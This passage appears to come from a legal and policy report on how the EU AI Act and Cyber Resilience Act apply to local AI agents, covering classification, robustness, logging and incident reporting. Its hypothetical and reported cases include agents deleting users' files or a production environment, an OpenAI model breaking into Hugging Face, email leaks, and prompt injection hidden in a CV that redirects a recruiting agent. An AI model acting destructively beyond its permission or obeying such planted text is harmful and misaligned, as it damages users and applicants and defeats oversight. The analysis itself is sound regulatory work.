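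A framework by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan for investigating a single incident separates three kinds of cause. System factors include how the developer trained the model. Contextual factors include the available tools and any malicious instructions in the material the agent read. Cognitive errors include misunderstanding the request. In the photo session, Claude made a cognitive error when it treated files with the same name as duplicates. The shortcut and the missing sandbox were contextual factors that turned this error into the loss of the receipts. Only Anthropic could properly investigate whether Claude's training made the error more likely.

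The framework also sets out which activity logs and system information an investigator needs. Sidhu and colleagues add that investigators need the organisational background, such as who approved a change in permissions and what safeguards were supposed to be in place. A company may have documents about this, but a private user probably has only a settings file, which may have changed since the incident. Agent programs could help by saving a copy of the settings with each transcript.

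Researchers haven't agreed on how to count incidents either. The email leak could be one incident with one cause, or a separate incident for each user or request. Its start and end dates are also debatable. It might have started when Anthropic first gave the model the address, or when Claude first sent the address to a website. It might have ended with the November fix, but the user who complained on 5 November was already running a version with that fix, and tests published four days later cast further doubt on that end date. Sidhu and colleagues note that reporting templates include an end date without defining whether it means the end of the fault or of the harm.

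AI also has no widely used system for studying near misses, as aviation and other high-risk industries routinely do. If a sandbox had stopped `tidy.py` from reaching the receipts, the user might have seen an error message and forgotten about it, and Anthropic would have had no particular reason to examine it. Yet Anthropic could learn from such a failure about a mistake that Claude makes on many computers, including ones without a sandbox. Blocked actions would be a good place to start collecting reports, because the agent program already detects them and could ask the user's permission to send a short description without file names.

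## EU duties on robustness and security

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Most coding agents and desktop assistants are not sold for high-risk uses, so the article doesn't apply to them. In the photo session, Claude's script deleted 340 scanned receipts. That would not breach Article 15, however carelessly Claude wrote the script. The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law, also covers ordinary software and will probably influence local agents' default settings more than Article 15 does.

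### When a local agent is high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one (Annex I of the Act). It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a sensitive use listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. Outside these groups, the Act mainly bans certain practices and requires some transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI. The European Commission cites an early estimate that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

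The AI Act classifies systems by their purpose, not their design. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists recruitment agents as high-risk, whereas the only AI Act duties it lists for coding agents concern transparency, even though most agents of both kinds share the same design. Accounting agents become high-risk if they assess creditworthiness. The freelance accountant's agent could therefore chase unpaid invoices without coming under Article 15, but the article would probably apply if the agent rated individual clients' creditworthiness.

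Whether an agent with many possible uses counts as high-risk depends largely on what its provider has written about it. The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as broadly useful counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes those uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption against broadly marketed systems.

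Anthropic markets Claude Code to programmers, so it has a good argument that recruitment isn't part of the product's purpose. The argument is weaker for Claude Cowork, because sorting job applications is ordinary office work. OpenClaw's purpose is broader still. The draft isn't binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December.

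Asking a person to approve the agent's decisions doesn't change its classification, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the draft. Dividing the work among several agents doesn't change it either, because the draft treats connected agents as one system, according to the law firm Freshfields. The draft leaves out only separable parts that do purely procedural or preparatory work. An agent that only renames application files might qualify for an exception, but one that ranks applicants almost certainly wouldn't, because the Act doesn't allow these exceptions for systems that profile people.

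### Who is the provider when an agent screens applicants

Suppose a company receives 400 applications for a job. Its HR manager gives Claude Cowork access to the folder of applications and asks it to rank the applicants and draft rejection emails. Recruitment is a high-risk use under Annex III of the EU AI Act, so someone should have the duties of a provider.

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of an AI system if it changes the intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. If Anthropic had clearly excluded recruitment as a use of Cowork in all its materials, the furniture company could become the provider. If Anthropic had marketed Cowork for every kind of office work, the draft guidelines suggest that the system was already high-risk when the company bought it, which would make Anthropic the provider and the company only a deployer.

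| Situation | Likely provider of the high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Anthropic consistently excludes recruitment, and the company uses Cowork for it anyway | The furniture company |
| Anthropic markets Cowork broadly without excluding recruitment | Anthropic |
| A software company sells a recruitment agent built on Claude | The software company |
| The furniture company builds a screening agent from OpenClaw and a downloaded model | The furniture company |

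It isn't clear whether a single prompt is enough to change a system's purpose. A skill that the HR manager writes to screen every new batch of applications looks more like a change of purpose than one question about one CV does. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that guidance on substantial modification is also coming.

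The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the original provider to help a new one by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. Anthropic could therefore use the same exclusion to make the furniture company the provider and avoid helping it.

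It is fair to protect a provider whose customer ignores a clear restriction, but this places the duties on the customer, which can't inspect the model and may not understand the agent program. Most small employers would be better off buying a product designed for recruitment than becoming the provider of a general agent.

A provider of a high-risk system also needs written agreements with the suppliers of its models and tools. The Omnibus exempts tools that are publicly available under an open-source licence, but not general-purpose AI models. The developer of a public, open-source MCP tool therefore doesn't need an agreement with the furniture company, but the developer of a downloadable model apparently does. It is hard to see how the model's developer could make one without knowing who has downloaded the model.

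The supplier arrangement also affects who enforces the rules. When one company develops both the model and the system, as with Claude Code and Codex, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises that company. National authorities supervise most other providers and deployers, so they would normally supervise the furniture company.

### The new dates

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. The Cyber Resilience Act has its own timetable, and its main duties begin nine days after the AI Act's rules for recruitment and other Annex III uses.

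| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 11 December 2027 | Main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products |

A recruitment agent on the EU market before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers further copies of the same type and model. Local agents change so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long, but this will depend on whether the authorities consider updates such as Claude Code's new default mode significant.

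### Article 15 on an unknown computer

Suppose a software company sells a recruitment agent that runs on recruiters' own computers. The agent reads applications from a folder, ranks them and sends emails. The company is clearly the provider of a high-risk system, but it doesn't know what computers its customers use.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. Even if the agent performs well in the seller's tests, one recruiter's PDF reader might drop the second column of every CV. An update from the model's provider might also change how the agent performs. The seller can't test every computer, and the word "appropriate" suggests it doesn't have to. But it could include its own PDF reader, use a fixed model version where possible, and have the agent process a few sample applications on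 each new machine before it ranks real applicants.

The seller must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) objects that this requirement assumes a correct answer, which many agent tasks don't have. Two sensible recruiters may well disagree about which candidate should rank first. The seller could still measure whether the agent reads qualifications and employment dates correctly, but that wouldn't show whether it ranks candidates well.

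The next requirement is resilience to errors and faults in the system or its environment, particularly those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. Suppose 30 of the 400 applications haven't finished downloading from the recruiter's cloud storage. The agent receives empty text for them and ranks those applicants last. The seller didn't know about the cloud storage, but that is a weak excuse, because missing text is an ordinary problem and the program could check for it and stop. Systems must be "as resilient as possible", so the requirement probably doesn't cover faults that nobody could have anticipated.

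According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backups and fail-safe plans. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that an agent's actions may be impossible to undo, leaving no clear "safe state" to return to. For example, a rejection email can't be undone once the applicant has read it. Files are easier to protect, because the agent program can copy them before changing them. The program could also hold rejection emails until the next morning. Both measures would work even if the recruiter had stopped reading approval prompts.

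Systems that continue to learn must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The model in a local agent normally doesn't learn on the user's machine, but the agent may keep notes. It might record that the recruiter rarely interviews people with career breaks, then rank such people lower, which makes them even less likely to be interviewed. Nannini and colleagues regard accumulated memory as a form of adaptiveness under the Act. It is less certain whether it also counts as learning under Article 15, but the harm to applicants would be the same either way.

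Article 15 also requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance. For example, a job applicant might hide white text in a CV telling the recruiter's agent to rank them first. The recruiter authorised the applicant only to submit a CV, so an applicant who gives the agent instructions should count as unauthorised.

Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise Article 15 for listing attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples but not prompt injection. The omission probably matters less than they suggest, since the general duty already covers hidden instructions, and the list includes inputs designed to make a model err. Deciding how much resistance is enough is harder, because Article 15 gives no figure against which to judge, for example, how often Apollo Research's attacks got past Claude Code's reviewer. Nolte,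 Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find legal shortcomings in these provisions.

### When the user has loosened the settings

Suppose the recruiter turns off the sandbox and the approval prompts because they slow the agent down. A hidden instruction in one CV then makes the agent send all 400 applications to a stranger. The attacker wasn't authorised to use the agent, even though the recruiter was authorised to change its settings.

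On a narrow reading of Article 15, the seller complies if the agent is secure under the conditions in its instructions. On a broad reading, the agent must also be reasonably secure under the conditions in which people are likely to run it.

The definition of intended purpose supports the narrow reading because it includes the conditions of use that the provider specifies. If the instructions require a sandbox and the recruiter ran the agent without one, the seller can argue that this was outside the intended purpose. But under the draft guidelines, limits on use must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials, so a seller that advertises an agent as able to work all night without interruptions can't easily rely on an inconspicuous warning in the manual.

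The Act's concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" favours the broad reading. It means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour, and providers must assess and manage the risks it creates. Many Claude Code sessions start in `bypassPermissions`, so a provider should foresee that users will turn off the checks. But this duty comes from Article 9 on risk management, and it doesn't prove that the agent must withstand every attack with all its protections off.

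A "substantial modification" is a change made after a product's release that the provider didn't plan for in its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. It must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Whoever makes such a change to a high-risk system can become its provider. Using a switch that the seller designed, documented and assessed is hardly an unplanned change, so it shouldn't make the recruiter the provider. The argument for treating the recruiter as the provider would be stronger if the recruiter's technician had rewritten the agent program to remove the sandbox.

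The broad reading therefore seems right for settings the seller offers, and the narrow reading for changes it never offered. A company selling a high-risk local agent can't control the customer's computer, but it can leave out a mode that removes every protection. The recruiter's employer may also be at fault, because deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions for use.

### Behavioural drift

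An agent's behaviour can also change without anyone deliberately altering its settings. Nannini and colleagues call this behavioural drift and conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act".

Providers need a way to distinguish expected adaptation from a substantial modification. A provider's original assessment can allow for some changes, but if the provider can't establish what has changed since then, it can't show that the assessment still applies. The Commission accepts that AI systems evolve, but it expects providers of high-risk systems to anticipate this and notes that a substantial modification may require a new assessment.

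Drift is particularly hard to trace on users' machines. In the recruitment example, the operator of an MCP tool might change how the tool converts dates, causing the agent to miscalculate applicants' experience. The seller's code would be unchanged, and the model provider would receive only the incorrect dates. To trace the error, an investigator would need a record of the tools, settings, standing instructions and model version behind each ranking. The recruiter's computer could store this record until someone needed it.

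The conclusion applies only to high-risk agents whose drift is untraceable. It supports keeping better records and keeping component versions fixed, not banning all agents that adapt. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, before the Omnibus became law, and worked from draft standards that may still change.

They advise providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This is manageable for a recruitment agent with five fixed tools, but practically impossible for a general agent that can run any command and connect to any MCP server. A company that wants to sell a local agent for high-risk work will probably have to remove much of what makes general agents useful.

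### Unfinished standards and the critics

Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones. A provider that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026, but the others were still in development.

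Nannini and colleagues identify separate drafts for robustness and cybersecurity. They report that the cybersecurity draft explicitly names open-ended code execution as a risk. Shell tools allow this kind of execution. They also argue that any security standard for agents that use tools will have to address where the system enforces limits on the agent's privileges.

Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. They say its treatment of robustness focuses on technical redundancy and neglects subtler failures, such as goals that gradually shift or faults that appear only after long use. They want the standards to address agents explicitly. Both work at The Future Society, a policy organisation that has separately predicted that the standards probably won't fully address agents' risks. The two assessments are therefore not independent.

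Better standards would help the recruitment agent's seller, but they wouldn't address one of the main incidents Gardhouse and Oueslati describe. By their account, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage. Coding agents normally fall outside Article 15, so even a standard for high-risk systems that dealt well with agents wouldn't bind Kiro's provider.

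The European Commission relies on the Act's existing definitions and also points to the separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable or influential ones. Providers of these models must consider the models' autonomous capabilities and use in agents when they manage risks. The AI Office has also invited bids for technical work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

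These model rules matter for local agents because they apply whether or not the use is high-risk. A model provider covered by them has to consider that people will connect its model to programs such as OpenClaw. But Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that the Commission hasn't explained exactly what assessing foreseeable uses in agents requires. The Commission is right that the law applies to agents, but a provider still can't look up how secure an agent has to be on a user's computer.

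### The Cyber Resilience Act's product requirements

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which include commercial software that connects to a device or network. It applies whether or not the software uses AI or is put to a high-risk use. Claude Code and Codex are installed programs, so they should fall within it. The law firm Steptoe says more cautiously that agents may have to comply when they are embedded in or form part of such products.

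The Act places most duties on the manufacturer, meaning the company that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, even free of charge. Remote processing may count as part of the product if the manufacturer designed it and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. Anthropic's servers are therefore probably part of Claude Code, but they are less likely to be part of OpenClaw, because OpenClaw's foundation didn't design them. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced guidance that covers remote processing and open-source software.

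Annex I of the Act requires products to have a secure default configuration and a way to return to it, unless the manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. The requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, so not every agent will necessarily need a sandbox. But a default that relied entirely on approval prompts would be hard to defend, given the evidence of approval fatigue.

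A secure default mainly helps people who never open the settings, and it gives everyone else a safe configuration to go back to. Users can still choose a less secure setting later. For software on a private computer, providing a secure default is a more realistic duty than guaranteeing that the user always keeps the sandbox on.

Manufacturers must also be able to fix vulnerabilities through security updates. Where applicable, products should install the updates automatically by default, while letting users opt out or postpone them. Manufacturers normally have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. For a local agent, these duties would clearly cover a flaw that lets a stranger's project folder change the settings before the user trusts it. Claude's decision to treat files with the same name as duplicates is harder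 to describe as a security vulnerability.

The lost receipts might come under a different requirement, that products protect stored data against changes the user hasn't authorised. The user authorised Claude to delete duplicate photos, not receipts in another folder. A manufacturer could reply that the Act covers cybersecurity, not mistakes by a program the user chose to run. The wording allows either argument. A sandbox limited to the photo folder would have avoided the dispute.

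Annex I also requires products to record and monitor relevant internal activity, including access to data and changes to it, and to let users opt out. Claude Code's local transcript records tool calls, but it isn't clear whether "internal activity" also includes what a script does after the agent starts it. Manufacturers don't have to collect the records under this requirement, so the records can stay on the user's machine. The AI Act has separate logging and reporting rules for high-risk systems.

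Products on the market before 11 December 2027 generally come under these requirements only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. The reporting duties apply even to unmodified products. As with the AI Act, frequent updates may bring older agents under the new rules, though ordinary security fixes shouldn't normally count as substantial modifications.

Under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. This doesn't apply to Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements. The recruitment agent's seller could therefore meet the security requirements and still breach Article 15 if the agent ranks applicants from empty files.

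### Open-source software

The AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they come under the rules on banned practices or transparency. The exemption can therefore cover OpenClaw when people use it to organise photos, but a company that turns it into a recruitment product can't avoid Article 15 by publishing the code. Developers of open-source models also have fewer documentation duties, unless their models have systemic risk.

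Under the draft classification guidelines, a general assistant like OpenClaw could be classed as high-risk because of its broad description, and so lose the open-source exemption, even though nobody designed it for a high-risk use. The foundation might answer that it hasn't placed the software on the market because it doesn't supply it commercially. The final guidelines should settle whether a general description on an open-source project's website is enough to make the software high-risk.

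The Cyber Resilience Act covers open-source software only when someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Supply can be commercial even if the software is free. Codex CLI is free and open source, but OpenAI uses it to sell access to its models, so OpenAI is probably a manufacturer with the full set of duties. A volunteer who contributes a fix to Codex is not a manufacturer. Microsoft sells Scout, which is based on OpenClaw, so it would be responsible for Scout and would have to check the open-source components in it.

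The Act sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations that provide sustained support for open-source projects intended for commercial use. The OpenClaw Foundation seems to fit this description, though OpenAI's donations and Steinberger's job there might lead a regulator to examine whether the project is non-commercial. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and meet some reporting duties. They don't have to meet the product requirements in Annex I, and authorities can't fine them for breaching the Act.

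Lighter duties make sense for organisations that give software away and may have little money, but as a steward, the OpenClaw Foundation would have no legal duty to turn on sandboxing by default. Microsoft would have to give Scout a secure default configuration, while someone who installs the original OpenClaw at home would depend on the foundation to provide one voluntarily.

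## EU duties to log, monitor and report

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs they control and report the serious incidents they know about. A local agent's log is usually on a customer's computer, so the agent's provider may have no log to keep and may never hear about an incident. The logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as agents that rank job applicants. Developers of the most capable models have separate duties that don't depend on how people use the model. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires makers of ordinary software to report some security problems.

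### Who has to keep the log

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. The article doesn't specify where the log must be stored, so a recruitment agent can comply by writing its log to the recruiter's disk.

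The log has to contain useful detail. When the recruitment agent received empty text for 30 of the 400 applications, a record of how much text it read from each file would have exposed the fault, which an entry of "400 files processed" would have hidden. Nannini and colleagues list two draft European standards that cover logging, one of which is devoted to it. Until the standards are final, each seller has to decide how much detail is enough.

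Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", and Article 26(6) uses the same words for the deployer. Each must keep its logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

| Where the recruitment agent's log is | Who must keep it |
|---|---|
| Only on the employer's computers | The employer |
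| Only on the seller's servers | The seller |
| In both places | Each keeps its own copy |
| On the laptop of a family choosing a nanny | Nobody |

The family isn't a deployer under the amended Act, because choosing a nanny is a "personal non-professional activity" (text reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The seller must still ensure that the agent can log, but the family can delete the log right away.

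A provider that never receives a log doesn't have to keep it. Article 21 lets authorities demand logs from a provider, but only those under its control. The Act doesn't define control. A provider that can open or delete logs remotely arguably controls them even when they are on a customer's disk, while one that only wrote the program probably doesn't.

The seller's design choices still affect whether the customer complies. Claude Code deletes its local transcripts after 30 days by default. If a recruitment agent did the same, an employer that never changed the setting would breach its duty to keep logs for six months. Article 13 requires the instructions to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect and store logs, but a six-month default would protect more employers than instructions would.

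If the agent runs on Claude, Anthropic may also have a copy of the model traffic. Anthropic isn't the provider of the recruitment system, so Article 19 doesn't require it to keep that copy. Nannini and colleagues treat a model and an agent built on it as two separate objects of regulation, even though they work as one product. Anthropic could therefore delete its copy after 30 days, while the employer has to keep its own records for six months.

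### Monitoring after the sale

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and the effort should be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

The recruitment agent's seller may not have to upload every log. It could have each installation rank the same set of invented applications once a month and return only the results. This test would detect a change in the model or a connected tool without any real applicant's data leaving the computer. But it would miss faults that depend on one employer's files, such as the half-downloaded applications, so the seller would also need to ask employers for error counts or give them a simple way to send part of a log. Just waiting for complaints would hardly count as active monitoring.

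Under Article 26(5), a deployer such as an employer must monitor the agent according to the instructions and pass relevant information to the seller. If the employer has reason to think that using the agent as instructed presents a risk, it must tell the seller and the authorities and stop using the agent. The family choosing a nanny has none of these duties, so the seller may get less information about the users least able to spot a fault.

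The EU's Digital Omnibus dropped a plan for a binding monitoring template. Instead, the European Commission must publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The rules for AI agents used in recruitment begin three months later, which leaves sellers little time to change how their products collect data.

Article 72 also requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. Nugteren objects in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that each provider examines only what its own system encounters and has no mechanism for sharing its findings. For instance, if an applicant's agent sends a garbled CV, the recruiter's log might show an unreadable file, while the log that explains why is on the applicant's laptop.

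### Reports on high-risk systems

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the definition mainly concerns harm that has already happened. If the recruiter notices the 30 empty files before sending any rejections, nobody has to file a report. By contrast, California's law on frontier models requires developers to report some deceptive behaviour by a model even if it hasn't yet harmed anyone.

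The most likely serious incident involving a recruitment agent is discrimination, which is hard for any one person to notice. The rejected applicant receives a single email, and the recruiter sees a ranking that looks reasonable. The pattern may appear only when someone compares hundreds of log entries, so the employer's computers can hold a full record of a serious incident that no one has noticed.

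Providers must report immediately after finding a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and they can send an incomplete report first. This threshold is sensible because causes are hard to identify. Nugteren cites research on multi-agent systems in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and remained unsure about 15–30% of them, even with full logs.

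The report normally goes to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. Under the Omnibus, it generally goes to the Commission's AI Office if the same company or group developed both the model and the system. The AI Office then informs the national authority. A software company that sells a recruitment agent built on Claude would still report to a national authority, while any report Anthropic had to make about the model would go to the AI Office. Nugteren warns that this splits the information about one incident between two channels. The Omnibus removes this split for products such as Claude Code, but not for agents that one company builds on another's model.

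The start date for Articles 72 and 73 is unclear. The Omnibus postponed most high-risk rules, including Articles 12, 19 and 26, but Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* therefore lists them as applying since 2 August 2026 to high-risk systems in regulated products. However, the article that defines which systems are high-risk was also postponed, and it is hard to see how a company could have to report on a system before the rule that classifies it as high-risk applies. The later dates seem the better reading, though a cautious provider would ask its authority.

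Guidance on Article 73 is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft in September 2025. The draft also addresses overlapping duties under other EU laws, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in late July 2026 that the final version had still not been published.

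### Models with systemic risk

Most local agents aren't high-risk systems, but many run on models that the Act classes as having systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to track and document serious incidents and report relevant information about them to the AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, whatever the agent is used for.

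The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, gives more detail in its Safety and Security chapter. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with Article 55 and demonstrate compliance another way.

Signatories agree to monitor their models after release. The Code's suggested methods include collecting user feedback, providing incident forms, watching public forums and analysing inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy. Signatories that also supply products built on their models must monitor the models within those products, so Anthropic must monitor its models in Claude Code. To find serious incidents, signatories also review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases, and make it easier for users to report them directly.

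None of this requires a company to inspect users' disks. If an agent deletes something important and the server receives only "done", the company depends, under the Code, on someone reporting the loss or writing about it publicly. This matters even more for open-weight models. Article 55 does not exempt them, so the developer of a downloaded model with systemic risk has the same duty to track incidents as Anthropic. But that developer receives no model traffic, so forums and news reports may be almost its only sources.

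A report under the Code covers the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the model's role, and signatories can state in it what they don't yet know. They update an unresolved case at least every four weeks, send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep the documentation for at least five years. This retention rule applies to what the company gathers about an incident, so it doesn't cover a transcript that a user deleted before anyone asked for it.

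The definition of a serious incident can cover small events. Harm to health and property must be serious, but the part on fundamental rights does not include the word "serious". Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so if Claude Code breached data protection law by sending users' email addresses to websites, one could argue that each leak was a serious incident. The final guidance should set a threshold, because it would be odd to treat the leak of a single address as a serious incident.

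It is also uncertain which attacks by a company's own agent the definition covers. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. The Commission doesn't have to wait for a report to ask about incidents. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

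### Security reports under the Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect their products' security, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* web page. The duty covers agent programs such as Claude Code, including versions already on the market.

A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it without the system owner's permission. If criminals used a flaw in Claude Code to run commands from a stranger's project folder, Anthropic would have to send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An incident counts as severe, even without an attacker, if it could damage the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions. An agent's own bad decision fits this description poorly.

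Manufacturers must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. The maker of a local agent may not know who these users are, especially if they have turned telemetry off, but a notice inside the program would still reach most of them.

Part of the reporting duty appears to apply to open-source stewards only from 11 December 2027, because the article that extends it to them does not take effect until then. The OpenClaw Foundation is probably one of these stewards.

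### The deadlines in one place

The periods below are maximums, and the AI Act expects earlier reports when possible. A "widespread infringement" is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act go to national response teams (CSIRTs) and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Rule | Event | Who reports to whom | What starts the clock | Deadline |
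|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Deployer to the provider, then to any importer or distributor and the authorities | Deployer identifies the incident | Immediately |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | Provider of the high-risk system to the national authority or AI Office | Provider or, "where applicable", deployer becomes aware of the incident | 2 days |
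| AI Act, Article 73 | Death | The same | The same | 10 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious incident | The same | The same | 15 days |
| Code of Practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Model provider to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Model provider becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days |
| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | The same | The same | 5 days |
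| Code of Practice | Death | The same | The same | 10 days |
| Code of Practice | Other serious incident | The same | The same | 15 days |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability | Manufacturer to the CSIRT and ENISA | Manufacturer becomes aware of it | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details, and a final report 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Severe security incident | The same | The same | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details, and a final report one month after those details |

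Article 55 sets no deadline in days. The Code's deadlines are commitments by its signatories, but a company that missed them would struggle to argue that it had reported without undue delay. Privacy law has a separate deadline for personal data breaches.

### A forum post about a clinic

Suppose the office manager of a small clinic asks Claude Code to free up space on the reception computer. Claude writes a script that deletes files the operating system needs, and the computer stops working before it can return a result. A patient's urgent referral is lost with it. On 1 March, the manager writes on a forum that Claude Code destroyed the computer and that the patient is now in intensive care.

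Anthropic's servers received the instruction and the script, then nothing more, just as if the user had closed the laptop. Article 73 doesn't apply because Claude Code isn't a high-risk system when it cleans up a disk. Assuming the model has systemic risk, Article 55 applies.

The broken computer probably isn't a serious incident by itself, because someone can reinstall the software and one clinic's reception desk is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. But a lost referral that delays a patient's treatment could qualify, since the definition includes harm that a system causes indirectly. The Code then allows 15 days to report it.

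An Anthropic employee reads the post on 4 March and asks for more information. On 9 March, the manager sends a transcript recovered from the disk, and the transcript confirms that Claude wrote the script. When did Anthropic "become aware"?

| Interpretation | Clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could have found the post | 1 March | 16 March |
| An employee has read the post | 4 March | 19 March |
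| Anthropic is reasonably certain | 9 March | 24 March |

The first interpretation is too broad, because being able to learn something isn't the same as knowing it. The other two have support elsewhere in EU law. Under guidance on medical devices, the reporting period starts on the day the first employee receives information about a possible incident. Under guidance on data breaches, it starts when a company is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, and the company may carry out a short investigation first.

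The middle date seems safest, because under the Code a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough, and a post that names the product, the damage and the patient's condition would usually provide one. Anthropic might fairly take a day or two to rule out an obvious hoax, but it shouldn't get five extra days because an office manager was slow to answer an email. If the transcript later showed that another program had deleted the files, Anthropic could correct its report.

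The result changes if the manager used OpenClaw and the post doesn't name the model. The OpenClaw Foundation has no incident duty under the AI Act in this case, because it supplies neither a high-risk system nor the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each read the post and have little reason to think their own model was responsible. Asking people to name the model when they report an incident would help more than shortening the deadline.

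Now suppose the clinic had bought an agent from a company to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and this agent disabled the computer. Emergency triage is a listed high-risk use, and the clinic would be the deployer. Once it identified the serious incident, it would have to contact the seller immediately and then the authorities. If it couldn't reach the seller, it would have to make the Article 73 report itself, and a forum post wouldn't fulfil either duty.

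It is less clear whether the seller's reporting deadline also runs from when the clinic learns of the incident. The phrase "where applicable" probably refers to cases where the deployer itself must report, because otherwise a seller could miss a two-day deadline before anyone had told it what happened.

Article 73 also requires the seller to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. An automatic update could alter a local agent in this way before the authorities are informed. The seller should therefore be able to pause both updates and log deletion on one customer's machine, with the customer's agreement.

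### Whether the law rewards not looking

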